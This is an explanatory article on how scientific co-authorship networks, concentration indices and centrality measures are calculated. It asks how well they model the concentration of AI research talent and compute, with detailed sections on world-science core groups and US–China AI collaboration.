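# Scientific co-authorship as a model for the concentration of AI research talent and compute

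## What co-authorship records, and how concentration and centrality are calculated

Scientists who work together usually publish together, and each lists their university, institute or company on the paper. Specialists in bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, have used these records to build maps since the 1960s. In a co-authorship network, the points are countries, institutions or people, and a link connects any two that share a paper. For science as a whole, the network of countries has a densely connected core of 14, with many other countries linked mainly to that core.

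In artificial intelligence, too, a few countries and companies employ most of the people who build the most capable systems and control most of the specialised chips. The United States has the largest share of AI computing power. If scientific co-authorship is a good model for AI, we might expect, for instance, that the centre will last for decades or that outsiders will get in by collaborating with it.

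How well co-authorship models the concentration of AI talent and compute matters for policy. A government that wants to restrict dangerous uses of AI or negotiate a safety agreement needs to know who can build advanced systems. A funder of AI safety research, which aims to keep such systems reliable and under human control, needs to know where people do that research and how close they are to the laboratories whose systems they worry about. Publication records are the easiest evidence to get on both points, because they are public, go back decades and cover nearly every country. But they don't cover a powerful model if the laboratory that trained it publishes nothing about it.

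### From an author's address to a link between countries

The National Science Board's *Discovery* (2025), part of the US government's biennial statistics on science, describes how the Board's analysts measure co-authorship between countries. They use Scopus, Elsevier's database of journal articles and conference papers, and assign each author to the country of their institutional address. They then link every pair of countries on a paper. An article by one author in the United States, two in France and one in Canada produces three links (US–France, US–Canada and Canada–France), each with a weight of one, regardless of how many authors each country has. The thickness of each link is the sum of its weights over all papers.

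The measures therefore depend on each author's affiliation, meaning the institution, and so the country, named on the paper, rather than on nationality or place of training. A Chinese citizen with a doctorate from Beijing who now works in Seattle counts as an American author, and a paper she writes with a Seattle colleague from India produces no international link. The Board adds that some authors list honorary posts and others have moved since they did the work.

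Scopus includes only work with an English title and abstract, so it undercounts countries whose researchers often publish in other languages. The Board leaves out working papers, which matters in AI because many results first circulate that way. It also removes journals and conference papers that it suspects of lacking proper peer review. Between 2008 and 2023, this filter removed about 13% of India's articles, 7% of China's, and 9% of articles in computer and information sciences. Using another database would also change the results, because coverage varies. A comparison that the Board cites found 27 million documents in Scopus and 23 million in its rival Web of Science, with only 18 million in both.

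Even a complete record of co-authored papers would not show exactly who worked with whom. The often-cited article *What is Research Collaboration?* calls co-authorship "no more than a partial indicator" of collaboration. People who worked together sometimes publish separately, and people sometimes share a paper without having worked together. The survey behind *What is co-authorship?* asked academic researchers across the United States about their closest collaborators, and some of those collaborators had never written a paper with them.

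### Whole and fractional counting

Suppose that two authors in the United States and one in China write a paper. How much of it belongs to each country?

Under whole counting, also called full counting, each country on a paper gets one full credit, so a US–China paper produces two credits. Under fractional counting, each paper carries one credit, which is split among the countries or institutions on it. Waltman and van Eck (2015), in *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method*, distinguish several variants of fractional counting, which split the US–China paper's credit differently.

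| Counting rule | United States | China | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole counting | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Fractional, equal credit per country | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Fractional, equal credit per organisation (US authors at one university) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Fractional, equal credit per organisation (US authors at two universities) | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Fractional, equal credit per author | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
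| First author only (first author in the US) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

So "fractional counting" can mean either a 2/3 to 1/3 split or an even one. Waltman and van Eck generally prefer to divide by author or by address. They argue that if nine of a paper's authors work at one organisation and the tenth at another, it is reasonable to assume that the nine contributed more, which an even split between the organisations hides. US government statistics divide by author, as do the figures from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that Hung (2025) analyses in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*. In those figures, a paper with four authors in the United States, one in China and one in France gives the countries 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6.

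Authors with two employers also complicate the division of credit. In an example from Waltman and van Eck, one of a paper's five authors lists addresses in two countries, and one of those countries appears on the paper only through this person. That country gets a third of the credit if countries share it equally, a fifth if addresses do, and a tenth if authors do. Hung concedes that fractional counting does not fully resolve such cases, for example a researcher with posts in both the United States and China, because the result depends on how the database records the affiliations.

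The choice between whole and fractional counting can change a country's standing. The glossary of the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Publications Output* gives American output in 2018 as 423,000 articles by fractional counting and 549,000 by whole counting, or 16.5% and 21.5% of the world total of 2,556,000. Countries whose researchers often work with foreign co-authors lose the most under fractional counting. Gauffriau et al. (2005) found that switching to it cut publications per million inhabitants by 10% for Japan, where about a fifth of papers had foreign co-authors, and by 45% for Iceland, where more than two thirds did.

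Whole counting measures how many papers a country took part in, and fractional counting estimates how much it contributed. With whole counts, the national totals add up to more than the number of papers in the world, as *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) points out, so countries' "shares" can sum to more than 100%. This is a problem for any measure of concentration, which needs shares of one fixed total. The National Science Board accordingly uses fractional counts for output and whole counts for international collaboration, and warns that the two sets of numbers are not directly comparable. *Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970-2018* (2020) reviews the many other methods, and starts from the view that the choice between whole and fractional counting is too simple a description of the field.

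Links need a counting rule of their own. Under full counting, the link between countries *i* and *j* is the number of papers on which both appear. Perianes-Rodriguez, Waltman and van Eck (2016), in *Constructing bibliometric networks*, propose a fractional alternative, in which a paper *k* with *n*ₖ participants adds

1 / (*n*ₖ − 1)

to the link between each pair of them. The "minus one" is there because nobody has a link to themselves: a participant in a paper with *n*ₖ names on it acquires *n*ₖ − 1 links, and this weight makes them sum to one. Perianes-Rodriguez and colleagues set the rule out for individual researchers, but it works for countries in the same way. The US–China paper adds 1 to the US–China link under either rule. The rules part company on big collaborations. A physics paper with authors in 50 countries creates 1,225 links, and full counting gives each of them as much weight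 as a paper that two countries wrote on their own. Fractional counting gives each of the 1,225 a weight of 1/49. Perianes-Rodriguez and colleagues recommend the fractional rule for many purposes, since otherwise a decision to write with 500 people weighs a hundred times as much as a decision to write with five.

### Concentration: who holds how much

Concentration is how much of a total a few holders have. Calculating it requires only a list of holders and their shares, not a network. Suppose the world has five countries, A to E, which publish 100 papers in total. After fractional counting, A has 50 papers, B has 30, C has 10, and D and E have 5 each.

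The Herfindahl index is the sum of the squared shares of all holders:

*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

For the five countries this is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.0025 + 0.0025 = 0.355. The index is 1 when one holder has everything, and it approaches 0 when very many holders each have a little. US antitrust authorities use it to judge whether a few firms dominate a market, often with shares in percent, which turns 0.355 into 3,550. Bibliometric researchers borrowed it from them. *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900-2007* (2008), for example, treats each paper as a firm and its citations as sales.

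A figure of 0.355 means little to most readers, so it helps to turn it upside down. The effective number of countries is

*N* = 1 / *H*

which here is 1/0.355, or 2.8. Five countries publish, but the concentration is what one would see if 2.8 countries of equal size shared all the papers. *Behind Recommender Systems* (2023), a study of a computing conference, uses this inverse index on the countries of the authors as a measure of the conference's geographical diversity.

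The Gini coefficient, familiar from statistics on income, measures inequality. One way to write it is

*G* = (sum of the differences between every pair of holders) / (*n* × total)

The five countries form ten pairs. A has 20 more papers than B, 40 more than C, and 45 more than each of D and E. The differences for the other six pairs add up to 80, which brings the total to 230. Dividing 230 by 5 × 100 gives 0.46.

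The Herfindahl index and the Gini coefficient measure different things, and they respond differently when 15 countries that publish nothing are added to the list. The Herfindahl index stays at 0.355, because the square of zero is zero. The Gini coefficient rises, although no country's output has changed. Each added country differs from the five publishers by a total of 100 papers, which adds 1,500 to the sum of differences and gives 1,730 / (20 × 100), or about 0.87. An analyst who includes every member of the United Nations will therefore report far more inequality than one who lists only the countries with a paper, and the two Gini figures cannot be compared.

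The Gini coefficient also doesn't reflect how many countries share the papers. It is 0 for two countries with 50 papers each and for twenty countries with 5 papers each. The Herfindahl indices are 0.5 and 0.05, which correspond to effective numbers of 2 and 20. This is a good reason to prefer the effective number when the question is how many governments would have to negotiate.

The Herfindahl index is sensitive to who counts as one holder. If B and C form a union and appear as one unit with 40 papers, the index rises from 0.355 to 0.415 and the effective number drops to 2.4. The Gini coefficient, however, falls to 0.43, so the same regrouping appears to increase concentration on one measure and reduce inequality on the other. Hung calculates a Herfindahl index for AI publications over 12 units, which include the whole European Union as well as France, Germany and Spain, so these three countries'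 papers enter the sum twice. The distortion is small because their shares are small, but it makes the index hard to compare with one that counts each country once.

Omitting small holders, on the other hand, has little effect on the Herfindahl index if the analyst still divides by the world total and not by the total for the listed countries. Twenty omitted countries with half a percent each would add only 0.0005.

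### Centrality: who has links to whom

Centrality is how well placed a point is in a network. It doesn't directly measure how much that point produces. The standard definitions come from the sociologist Linton Freeman, who complained in *Centrality in Social Networks* (1979) that there were so many measures, some of them so complicated, that it was hard to tell what they measured. He reduced them to a few clear ideas.

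Degree centrality is the number of partners a point has. To compare networks of different sizes one divides by the largest possible number, which is every point except the point itself:

*C*_D = (number of partners) / (*n* − 1)

Betweenness centrality depends on shortest paths. If D and E have never written together but both have written with C, the shortest path from D to E runs through C and is two links long. For each pair of other points one asks what fraction of the shortest paths between them passes through the point in question, adds up these fractions, and divides by the number of such pairs:

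*C*_B(*k*) = [ sum over pairs *i*, *j* of *g*ᵢⱼ(*k*) / *g*ᵢⱼ ] / [ (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2) / 2 ]

Here *g*ᵢⱼ is the number of shortest paths between *i* and *j*, and *g*ᵢⱼ(*k*) is the number of those that go through *k*.

Suppose that 92 of the five countries' 100 papers are purely domestic and the other eight are joint papers, two between C and each of the other four countries. Each side of a joint paper gets half a credit, so the totals are still 50, 30, 10, 5 and 5. The network is a star in which C has four partners and every other country has one. Leaving C out, there are six pairs of countries, and the only path between the two countries in each pair runs through C. C's betweenness is therefore 6/6 = 1, the highest possible value, while A has a betweenness of 0 even though it publishes half of the papers.

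If A and B also write together, replacing one domestic paper each with two joint papers, every country's total stays the same. C is no longer on the shortest path between A and B, so it connects only five of the six pairs and its betweenness falls to 5/6.

| Country | Papers (fractional) | Partners, star | Betweenness, star | Partners, with A–B link | Betweenness, with A–B link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
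| A | 50 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5/6 |
| D | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The concentration of papers is the same in both versions (Herfindahl 0.355, effective number 2.8, Gini 0.46) because only the links have changed. Adding a link between B and D shows why the formula needs fractions. A can then reach D through B or C, so each is credited with half of that pair. C's betweenness drops to 3.5/6, or 0.58, and B's rises from 0 to 0.08.

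A country can thus be at the centre of a network while producing little, or at the edge while producing a lot. In practice, high output and centrality often go together, because countries with many researchers have more chances to find partners. Most of the confusion between them probably comes from this overlap and from the habit of calling both "the centre". Different measures of centrality can also coincide in simple cases. *A Graph-theoretic perspective on centrality* notes that Freeman's three concepts (the third is closeness, which depends on the distance to all other points) all reach their maximum at the middle of a star-shaped network.

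In a network of countries, degree and this form of betweenness treat a link as present or absent, so one joint paper in a decade counts the same as ten thousand. The National Science Board also reports node strength, the sum of the weights of a country's links, which does reflect volume. Once a path joins every country to every other, each new direct link lowers the sum of all the countries' betweenness scores, although a single country's score can rise, as B's did. If every country has written with every other, all the betweenness scores are 0. The choice of which countries to include affects degree and betweenness too. If the 15 countries without papers join the star as isolated points, C's relative degree falls from 1 to 4/19 and its betweenness from 1 to 6/171, or 0.04, even though C still has the same partners.

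Freeman interpreted betweenness as a potential for control, because someone on the path between two others can withhold or distort the messages that pass between them. That makes sense for rumours or telephone switchboards, but less so for published research, which D can read without asking C. The Board's milder interpretation fits papers better. It describes countries with high betweenness as brokers that connect research communities which do not publish together.

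Large countries have thick links with almost everybody, and for many purposes one wants to know which links are thicker than size alone would predict. The general tool for this is a null model, a randomised network with the same totals as the real one, against which the analyst compares each real link. US government statistics use a shortcut, the index of collaboration:

*IC*ₓᵧ = (*C*ₓᵧ / *C*ₓ) / (*C*ᵧ / *C*_w)

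*C*ₓᵧ is the number of papers that countries *x* and *y* wrote together, *C*ₓ and *C*ᵧ are their total numbers of international papers, and *C*_w is the world total. A value above 1 means that the pair collaborates more than expected. In the five-country world with the A–B link, there are ten international papers. A and B have four each, and C has eight. A has written two papers with B and two with C. The index is (2/4) / (4/10) = 1.25 for A and B, and (2/4) / (8/10) = 0.63 for A and C. A's tie with C is weaker by this measure, despite the equal number of joint papers, because C writes with every country and so has more international papers.

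The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *AI index of collaboration, by region, country, or economy pairs* (2023) is a network diagram of the 60 largest producers of AI research between 2003 and 2022. It shows lines only for pairs with an index above 1, so a country with few lines may still have dozens of partners with which its index is 1 or lower.

### When the model carries over to AI

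Two conditions have to hold before anyone can use the co-authorship network as a model for the distribution of AI talent and computing power.

The 14-country core of world science is a finding about centrality, since it describes who writes with whom, while the American share of AI computing power is a finding about concentration. The example of Country C shows that one measure can't substitute for the other. A sound comparison would match links with links, and shares of scientific papers with shares of AI researchers or chips, using the same kind of holder on both sides.

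Two countries that start writing papers together take no partner away from a third, and anyone can read what they publish. By contrast, a chip training one model is unavailable for another, and Toronto loses a researcher who moves to San Francisco. So the mechanisms that keep a core in place in science might be weak or absent in AI, or AI might have stronger ones. The attribution rule, which assigns a paper, a person or a chip to a country, also has to be the same for science and AI. A paper from an American company's London laboratory has a British address, but a count by ownership would make it American.

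The measure must also be valid, meaning that it tracks what its users want to measure, and this has to be tested against independent evidence. For AI, that would mean checking whether a publication measure, such as each country's share of papers, ranks countries in the same order as evidence on chips, researchers or model performance, and whether it changes when they do. Checking one publication count against another does not help much, because both have the same gaps.

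Bibliometric researchers have not always done this. *Validation of counting methods in bibliometrics* (Gauffriau, 2020) examines how the studies that introduced counting methods validated them, and whether later users applied the methods for the purposes their inventors intended. Misuse is a concrete risk for AI. Hung attributes part of the fall in the American share of AI publications to researchers who left universities for company laboratories, whose work is less likely to appear in OpenAlex, the database used to calculate that share. If that is right, a country's share of papers can shrink while its laboratories get stronger.

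## World science: a core group of countries

In 1990 about one in ten papers in the Science Citation Index, a database of leading scientific journals, had authors in more than one country. By 2005 nearly one in four did. Leydesdorff and Wagner (2008), in *International Collaboration in Science and the Formation of a Core Group*, studied how this growth changed the network of countries. After correcting for the size of countries, they found that the group at the centre had shrunk to 14 members by 2005, although they had expected it to grow.

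### How Leydesdorff and Wagner arrived at fourteen

They counted articles, reviews, letters and notes for 1990, 2000 and 2005, about 509,000 documents in 1990 and 735,000 in 2005. The result surprised them, so they repeated the whole analysis with data for 2006 and got much the same result.

International papers rose from 51,596 in 1990 to 121,432 and then to 171,402 in 2005, close to a straight line. The institutional addresses on those papers rose faster, from 147,411 to 398,503 to 618,928, and fitted an exponential curve very well. The average international paper listed 2.86 addresses in 1990 and 3.61 in 2005. Leydesdorff and Wagner saw this as support for the idea that international collaboration was inflating, with more institutions on each joint paper.

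With only three data points, though, it is hard to tell an exponential curve from a straight line. A line fits the addresses almost as well (r² of about 0.98, against more than 0.99 for the curve), and the exponential growth did not last. If the pace of 2000–2005 had continued, there would have been about 1.05 million addresses in 2011. *International Collaboration in Science* (Leydesdorff, Wagner and colleagues, 2013) reports 825,664.

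Leydesdorff and Wagner identified the centre of the network using the *k*-core, a group of countries in which each has co-authored papers with at least *k* others in the group. They first counted any joint paper as a link, which gave a core of 35 countries in 1990, 53 in 2000 and 64 in 2005.

The United States dominates such a network because of its size, so they also calculated a normalised version. They divided each pair of countries' joint papers by the geometric mean of the two countries' totals, a measure called the cosine, and dropped every link with a value of 0.01 or less. Two countries with 10,000 papers each therefore need more than 100 joint papers to be linked, while two with 100 papers each need only two. By this rule, the core had 22 countries in 1990, 21 in 2000 and 14 in 2005. They compared the network to a volcano whose base widens while its summit gets higher and steeper.

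The 14 countries in the normalised core were the United States, Russia, Switzerland and 11 members of the European Union. Denmark, Finland and Portugal had dropped out, and Canada, Japan and China were also absent. Since a list of the world's leading scientific countries would hardly leave out Canada and Japan, the normalised core must instead measure how densely countries co-author papers with each other relative to how much they publish. European countries do well on this measure, partly because the European Commission favours research proposals from several member states.

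In the normalised network, the American share of betweenness (how often a country lies on the shortest path between two others) fell from 27.8% in 1990 to 5.9% in 2005, while France's rose from 25.2% to 31.0%. But Sudan, Colombia and Namibia also scored higher than the United States in 2005. Leydesdorff and Wagner attribute such scores to chance, because some developing countries have very scattered partners. That seems right, but it makes the American fall weaker evidence of a real decline in centrality.

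### Fourteen, 42 or 114

Leydesdorff and colleagues placed 42 of the 201 countries in the 2011 co-authorship network at its centre. They concluded that the leading group had tripled from about 14 countries in some five years, and that the earlier worry about a few countries monopolising the network no longer applied. However, the two counts are not directly comparable, because the earlier one used normalised links and the later one used raw links.

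Other studies of the same database show how much the size of the core depends on the rule used. *Mapping Global Science Using International Co-authorships* (Wagner and Leydesdorff, 2003) also used the cosine, but with a stricter cut-off of 0.05, and found a core of six countries in 1990 and eight in 2000. *The Continuing Growth of Global Cooperation Networks in Research* (Wagner, Park and Leydesdorff, 2015) extended the raw series to 2011 and found a core of 114 countries.

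| Year | Any joint paper is a link | Cosine above 0.01 | Cosine of 0.05 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 35 | 22 | 6 |
| 2000 | 53 | 21 | 8 |
| 2005 | 64 | 14 | – |
| 2011 | 42 or 114 | – | – |

In 2000, the core had 53, 21 or 8 members, depending on the rule. Even the direction of change depends on the rule, since between 1990 and 2000 the core grew at the stricter cut-off but shrank by one country at the looser one. For 2005, dropping the normalisation alone raises the core from 14 to 64 countries, which is more than enough to account for the rise from 14 to 42, so that tripling is not evidence that the core widened.

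The raw series for the size of the core uses one rule throughout, and it nearly doubled between 1990 and 2005. The 2011 figure of 114 needs more caution. The same table lists 12,029 links for that year but puts the share of possible country pairs with a link at 30%, which is only about 6,000 of the 20,100 pairs that 201 countries can form. The 2005 count of 9,400 links has the same problem. Both counts probably include each link twice, in which case the number of links tripled between 1990 and 2011 rather than growing sixfold. It is hard to tell whether the mistake also affected the size of the core.

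Zelnio's *The Global Structure of International Scientific Collaborations* provides better evidence that the core really widened. It applies one method to five fields over three periods. Zelnio ranked countries by their number of international collaborations and looked for the point where the distribution bends, separating a small group of very active countries from the rest. Between the period up to 1992 and 2001–2008, the core grew from 13 countries to 26 in astronomy, from 9 to 18 in nutrition, from 7 to 17 in oceanography, from 10 to 23 in energy research and from 7 to 29 in nanotechnology. China was in none of the five cores in the first period, three in the second and all five in the third.

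Zelnio calculated a second core based on the number of papers and required a country to be in both cores. India published enough on nutrition to enter the core for output, but less than 7% of its papers there had foreign co-authors before 2000, which kept it out of the core for collaboration. Switzerland collaborated a great deal but published too little to enter the core for output.

The core therefore did grow, by a factor of about two to four over some twenty years, but this did not make the periphery more important. In astronomy the core's share rose from 84% to 92% as it took in new members, and Zelnio thinks the countries still outside are increasingly isolated.

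### What a joint paper proves

All these counts depend on joint papers, and a long-standing objection is that these are only a partial sign of collaboration. Leydesdorff and colleagues accept this, citing Katz and Martin (1997) and Laudel (2002).

Defenders of co-authorship counts reply that nobody shares authorship without a reason, so a joint paper is at least a sign of esteem and of a shared contribution. The paper is also the outcome that matters most if one thinks of science as a system of publications, because researchers make their new claims in papers. And anyone can repeat the count every year with the same method.

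The last of these arguments is the strongest. If joint papers miss a fairly constant share of collaboration, they still show the trend even though they understate its level. The argument from esteem is weaker, since some people are listed as authors as a courtesy. Leydesdorff and Wagner also kept papers on which a single author lists addresses in two countries, reasoning that such a person has colleagues in both places. One researcher with employers in two countries can therefore create an international link alone. If such double appointments became more common between 1990 and 2005, they account for some of the growth in addresses.

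Stray papers distort the raw network most, because one paper is enough to create a link. Leydesdorff and Wagner chose their cut-off of 0.01 partly to remove such papers, for instance those a student publishes with a former supervisor after returning home. Normalisation therefore corrects for size and also answers part of the objection, but it excludes countries like Canada.

### Why science concentrates, and how newcomers get in

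The older explanation comes from the sociologists Joseph Ben-David and Edward Shils, and later from Thomas Schott. One country after another has served as the centre of world science, and countries on the periphery build their own capacity by copying the centre's way of organising research and its standards of excellence. Wagner and colleagues cite a similar history in which scientific leadership, along with economic, political and military power, passed from France to Germany in the nineteenth century, to Britain in the early twentieth and to the United States in the mid-twentieth.

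On this account, a newcomer starts at a disadvantage because it depends on the centre for partners and standards, and it can reach the top only if the centre moves. Zelnio adds that the structure fixes the status of scientists and institutions in advance, which discourages peripheral countries from investing in their own people.

Wagner and Leydesdorff (2005), in *Network Structure, Self-Organization and the Growth of International Collaboration in Science*, argue that the need to learn from a scientific centre no longer explains international collaboration. The most advanced countries, which had no such need, also collaborated more in the 1990s. Several centres were competing for partners, and small countries often joined through a regional hub such as South Africa. Expensive equipment cannot explain the growth either, because collaboration also rose in fields that need none. Wagner, Whetsell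 and Leydesdorff (2016) repeat that they could not link the growth in six specialties to equipment or access to materials.

Their alternative is self-organisation. Researchers want recognition, and a well-known partner helps them get it, so they prefer to work with people who already have many partners. Network scientists call this preferential attachment. In the simplest version, somebody with 40 co-authors is four times as likely to attract the next newcomer as somebody with 10, and the gap grows as more newcomers join. A few people become hubs without any authority choosing them. *Measuring the Globalization of Knowledge Networks* (2009) suggests that this works more freely between countries than within them, because political requirements and social obligations interfere less. The main exception is the European Union, where funding rules steer people towards foreign partners.

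Wagner and Leydesdorff studied 19,147 articles published in 2000 in 65 journals across six specialties. Under preferential attachment, the share of authors with *k* partners should fall as a fixed power of *k*. They found exponents from 2.25 for mathematical logic to 3.61 for virology, but the rule held only in the middle of each distribution. They interpret the authors with the fewest partners as newcomers, and those with the most as an elite that no longer competes for partners and picks juniors to work with.

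This is suggestive, but it describes only one point in time. Showing that well-connected authors gain partners faster than others would require following the same authors for years, and other processes can produce similar distributions.

If scientific collaboration is self-organising, newcomers should enter easily but advance slowly. They get in by working with an established researcher, who can choose among many candidates, and they carry most of the burden of the collaboration. A country whose scientists are good enough to be useful partners can join without waiting for the centre to move. But if researchers chose partners only by their existing links, the countries with the most links would stay ahead, and China's rise would be hard to explain.

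### The core since 2001

Wagner and Cai (2026), in *Network Evolution and National Interests*, add that partners also differ in how attractive they are for reasons other than their connections. In this "fitness" model, which the physicists Ginestra Bianconi and Albert-László Barabási proposed in 2001, the chance of getting the next link is proportional to fitness times existing links. A country with 90 links and a fitness of 1 scores 90, and one with 30 links and a fitness of 4 scores 120, so the country with fewer links gets more of the new partners. Wagner and Cai think China's growing research quality gave it this sort of advantage.

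Wagner and Cai took 136.6 million articles, notes and letters from 2001 to 2024 from OpenAlex, an open database of publications. They left out conference papers, a serious omission for computer science, and dropped countries with fewer than ten international papers in a given year. The share of countries in the densest core rose from about 28% in 2003 to 55% in 2024. Each member had at least 45 partners within the core at the start and about 102 at the end. China was outside this core in 2001 and inside it by 2022. The method stays the same throughout, so the widening is real, but it is measured on raw data. They do not report a normalised core, so their data cannot show whether the group of 14 has grown or shrunk.

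The betweenness of the United States fell from about 0.17 in 2003 to 0.035 in 2024. Britain's fell from 0.085 to 0.02, and China's stayed close to zero. When Wagner and Cai weighted the links by the number of joint papers, however, the American score changed very little and was still about 0.91 in 2024, against about 0.10 for China.

They explain the difference with the sociologist Ronald Burt's theory of structural holes. A structural hole is a missing link between two groups that share a contact, who benefits from connecting them. Holes tend to close because the groups have a reason to deal with each other directly. In 2003 the United States was on about 99% of the shortest paths between China and its partners. By 2024 this share had fallen to 87%, and to 78% for Germany and 70% for Britain. American researchers kept their many joint projects but lost much of their role as go-betweens.

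Some of that fall comes from how betweenness is calculated, because scores shrink as more pairs of countries co-author papers directly. So the 80% drop should not be read as a decline in American science, as Wagner and Cai also warn.

Shulgin, Zinkina and Butova (2018), in *Historical Evolution of Global Scientific Collaboration*, found almost the opposite when they drew only one link per country, to its most frequent partner. Between 1991 and 2016 the United States became the main partner of more and more countries. When they removed it from the network, regional groups appeared around Britain, Germany, France, Spain, China and Japan, and the number of such centres had grown. By volume, then, the network still has one dominant hub, with these smaller ones below it.

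Neither theory fully explains these changes. The centre-periphery theory implies that another country should have taken over the go-between role that the United States lost, but no single country did. Self-organisation explains this better, but politics also had an effect. China's reliance on American intermediaries started to fall sharply around 2017–2018, when tensions over research security began. Around 2018–2019, the groups of countries that collaborate closely also became less distinct for China, Britain and the United States at the same time, which Wagner and Cai had not predicted and cannot explain.

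The evidence for China as the cause is also limited. In most fields, China's share of international papers in earlier years predicted later changes in the network, but so did the shares of other large scientific countries. This therefore does not show that China in particular was the cause.

### Adding links and getting in

Anyone who uses world science as an analogy for AI takes over two properties of this network.

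Countries can add co-authorship links without taking them from others. China had links with about 51% of its possible partner countries in 2003 and about 91% in 2024. The United States and Britain were already near the maximum in 2003 and had moved closer to it by 2024.

This holds for the existence of links more than for their strength, since researchers have limited time. Wagner and Leydesdorff found that in 2000, researchers in countries that often co-authored papers with England were less likely to co-author with Americans. They concluded that the United States, Britain and Germany were competing for partners.

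The network is also easy to enter. Indonesia had only 559 papers in the 2011 data, but they connected it to 86 countries. A scientist who wants a foreign co-author needs something to contribute and, usually, a meeting in person, because nearly all collaborations begin face to face. Reaching the centre is much harder and has become more so. The least active member of Zelnio's astronomy core had 1,147 international collaborations in 1993–2000 and 2,937 in 2001–2008.

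## Published AI research: two national hubs

By number of joint papers, the United States and China are at the centre of AI research. Researchers in the two countries wrote 13,631 AI articles together between 2003 and 2022, more than any other pair, according to the National Science Board's *Artificial Intelligence Publication Output and International Collaboration* (2023). Each of the ten most prolific pairs includes at least one of them. The highest-ranked pair without either is the United Kingdom and Germany, in eleventh place with 2,166 articles.

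Other databases give higher totals but the same ranking. The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025) cites the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, which found more than 46,000 US–China papers in a decade. *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025) reports that the research technology company Digital Science, using its own database, found that China was the strongest AI collaborator of the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

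The Board points out that the two countries' central position may simply follow from how much they publish, so it does not necessarily mean they are unusually close partners. Two very large producers will have many joint papers even if their researchers tend to avoid each other. Maps of the network can add to the impression of closeness. *AI collaboration network, by country* (2024), from NCSES, the government centre behind these statistics, shows only pairs with at least 400 joint articles, so it omits most of small countries' links.

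### Testing a link against chance

Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, asked how many joint papers each pair of countries would have if partners were matched at random. They used OpenAlex data on 1,992,760 AI papers from 1990 to 2021 and 1,239,696 non-AI papers that cite them, leaving out papers for which they could find no country. For each year, they built one network of joint papers between countries and another of citations between countries.

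Measuring the strength of a research link between two countries takes more than counting joint papers. In 2021, researchers in Italy and France wrote 198 AI papers together, almost four times the 52 written by researchers in Tunisia and France. But France accounted for almost 15% of Tunisia's 352 international collaborations that year, compared with about 5% of Italy's 3,630.

Percentages have a weakness too, because a country with only a few partners will have a high percentage with each of them. Gallo and colleagues therefore used a null model, the Enhanced Configuration Model, that accounts for how many partner countries and how many collaborations each country had in each year. Among the probability distributions over networks that match these totals on average, the model uses the one with the highest entropy, so the networks are otherwise as random as possible.

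From this distribution they drew 500 random networks for each year. They then compared the real number of joint papers for each pair with the numbers in the random networks:

*z* = (real number − average in the random networks) / standard deviation in the random networks

If two countries wrote 200 papers together, and they averaged 50 in the random networks with a standard deviation of 50, their *z*-score is 3. Gallo and colleagues called a link significant if its *z*-score averaged more than 2 from 2017 to 2021.

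By this test, the United States had significant links with 46 countries across South America, Europe, Africa and Asia. China had significant links with 17, mostly neighbours and countries with old ties to it, such as Pakistan and Vietnam. The two had similar numbers of international collaborations, so the difference is in how widely their researchers' close partnerships are spread.

The link between the United States and China was not significant. The two countries have published more joint AI papers than any other pair since 2008, and the number kept growing up to 2021, but the model predicted a larger number and faster growth.

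Europe's position in the AI network also differs from its position in the world-science network, where 11 of the 14 countries in Leydesdorff and Wagner's normalised core belonged to the European Union. The EU countries and Britain together had more international AI collaborations than either the United States or China, but Britain, Germany, Italy and France had significant links with smaller neighbours and none with each other. Some of this difference may come from the method, since Leydesdorff and Wagner used the cosine rather than a random network.

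### How demanding the test is

In the model's random networks, the number of joint papers between two linked countries follows a geometric distribution, whose standard deviation is about equal to its average when the average is large. A *z*-score above 2 for two big countries therefore requires more than about three times as many joint papers as the model predicts. The National Science Board uses an index of collaboration that rates a link as stronger than expected whenever the number of joint papers is above the expected number, so the two methods can easily disagree.

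If two big countries wrote no papers together, the *z*-score would be about −1, the lowest it can go. So the main model could never have shown the US–China link to be two standard deviations weaker than expected, even if collaboration had stopped entirely. Gallo and colleagues are aware that the spread is too wide because each country's total varies from one random network to the next. When they corrected for this, the US–China shortfall became more pronounced.

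A second property of the model matters more for the idea of two poles. The average number of joint papers for a linked pair is

1 / (1 − *y*ᵢ*y*ⱼ)

where *y* is a number that the model fits to each country, and which is close to 1 for countries with very many collaborations. With made-up values of *y* for a small, a medium-sized and a large country, the formula gives these averages:

| Pair | Values of *y* | Average joint papers |
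|---|---|---|
| Small and medium | 0.7 and 0.98 | 3.2 |
| Small and large | 0.7 and 0.999 | 3.3 |
| Medium and large | 0.98 and 0.999 | 48 |
| Large and large | 0.999 and 0.999 | 500 |

The model predicts that the small country will write almost the same number of papers with the medium-sized country as with the large one. It also assigns a great many of the large countries' papers to collaborations between large countries. Researchers in large countries spread their partnerships more widely than that, so these countries tend to write fewer papers together than the model predicts.

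This probably explains part of the US–China result. It may also help explain why Gallo and colleagues found that the biggest producers of AI papers, including those in the European Union, are mostly drifting apart. When two countries' paper output is growing fast, a widening gap between them is weak evidence that their researchers have become less willing to work together.

The comparison of 46 partners with 17 is more reliable. Because the United States and China are both very large in this network, the model predicts that a small country such as Tunisia will write about the same number of papers with each. If more small countries pass the test with the United States, it is because their researchers write more papers with Americans than with Chinese researchers.

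### Countries that lean one way or both ways

Gallo and colleagues also followed each pair of countries from 2000 to 2021. For each year they calculated one *z*-score for joint papers and another for citations in both directions, giving each pair a path over time. They smoothed the paths, rescaled them to the same range and sorted them by shape into four groups. In one group both scores rise (convergence), and in another both fall (divergence). In the other two, the citation score rises or falls but the collaboration score does not follow the same trend.

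For the 30 countries that publish the most AI research, they then looked at the paths with the United States and with China.

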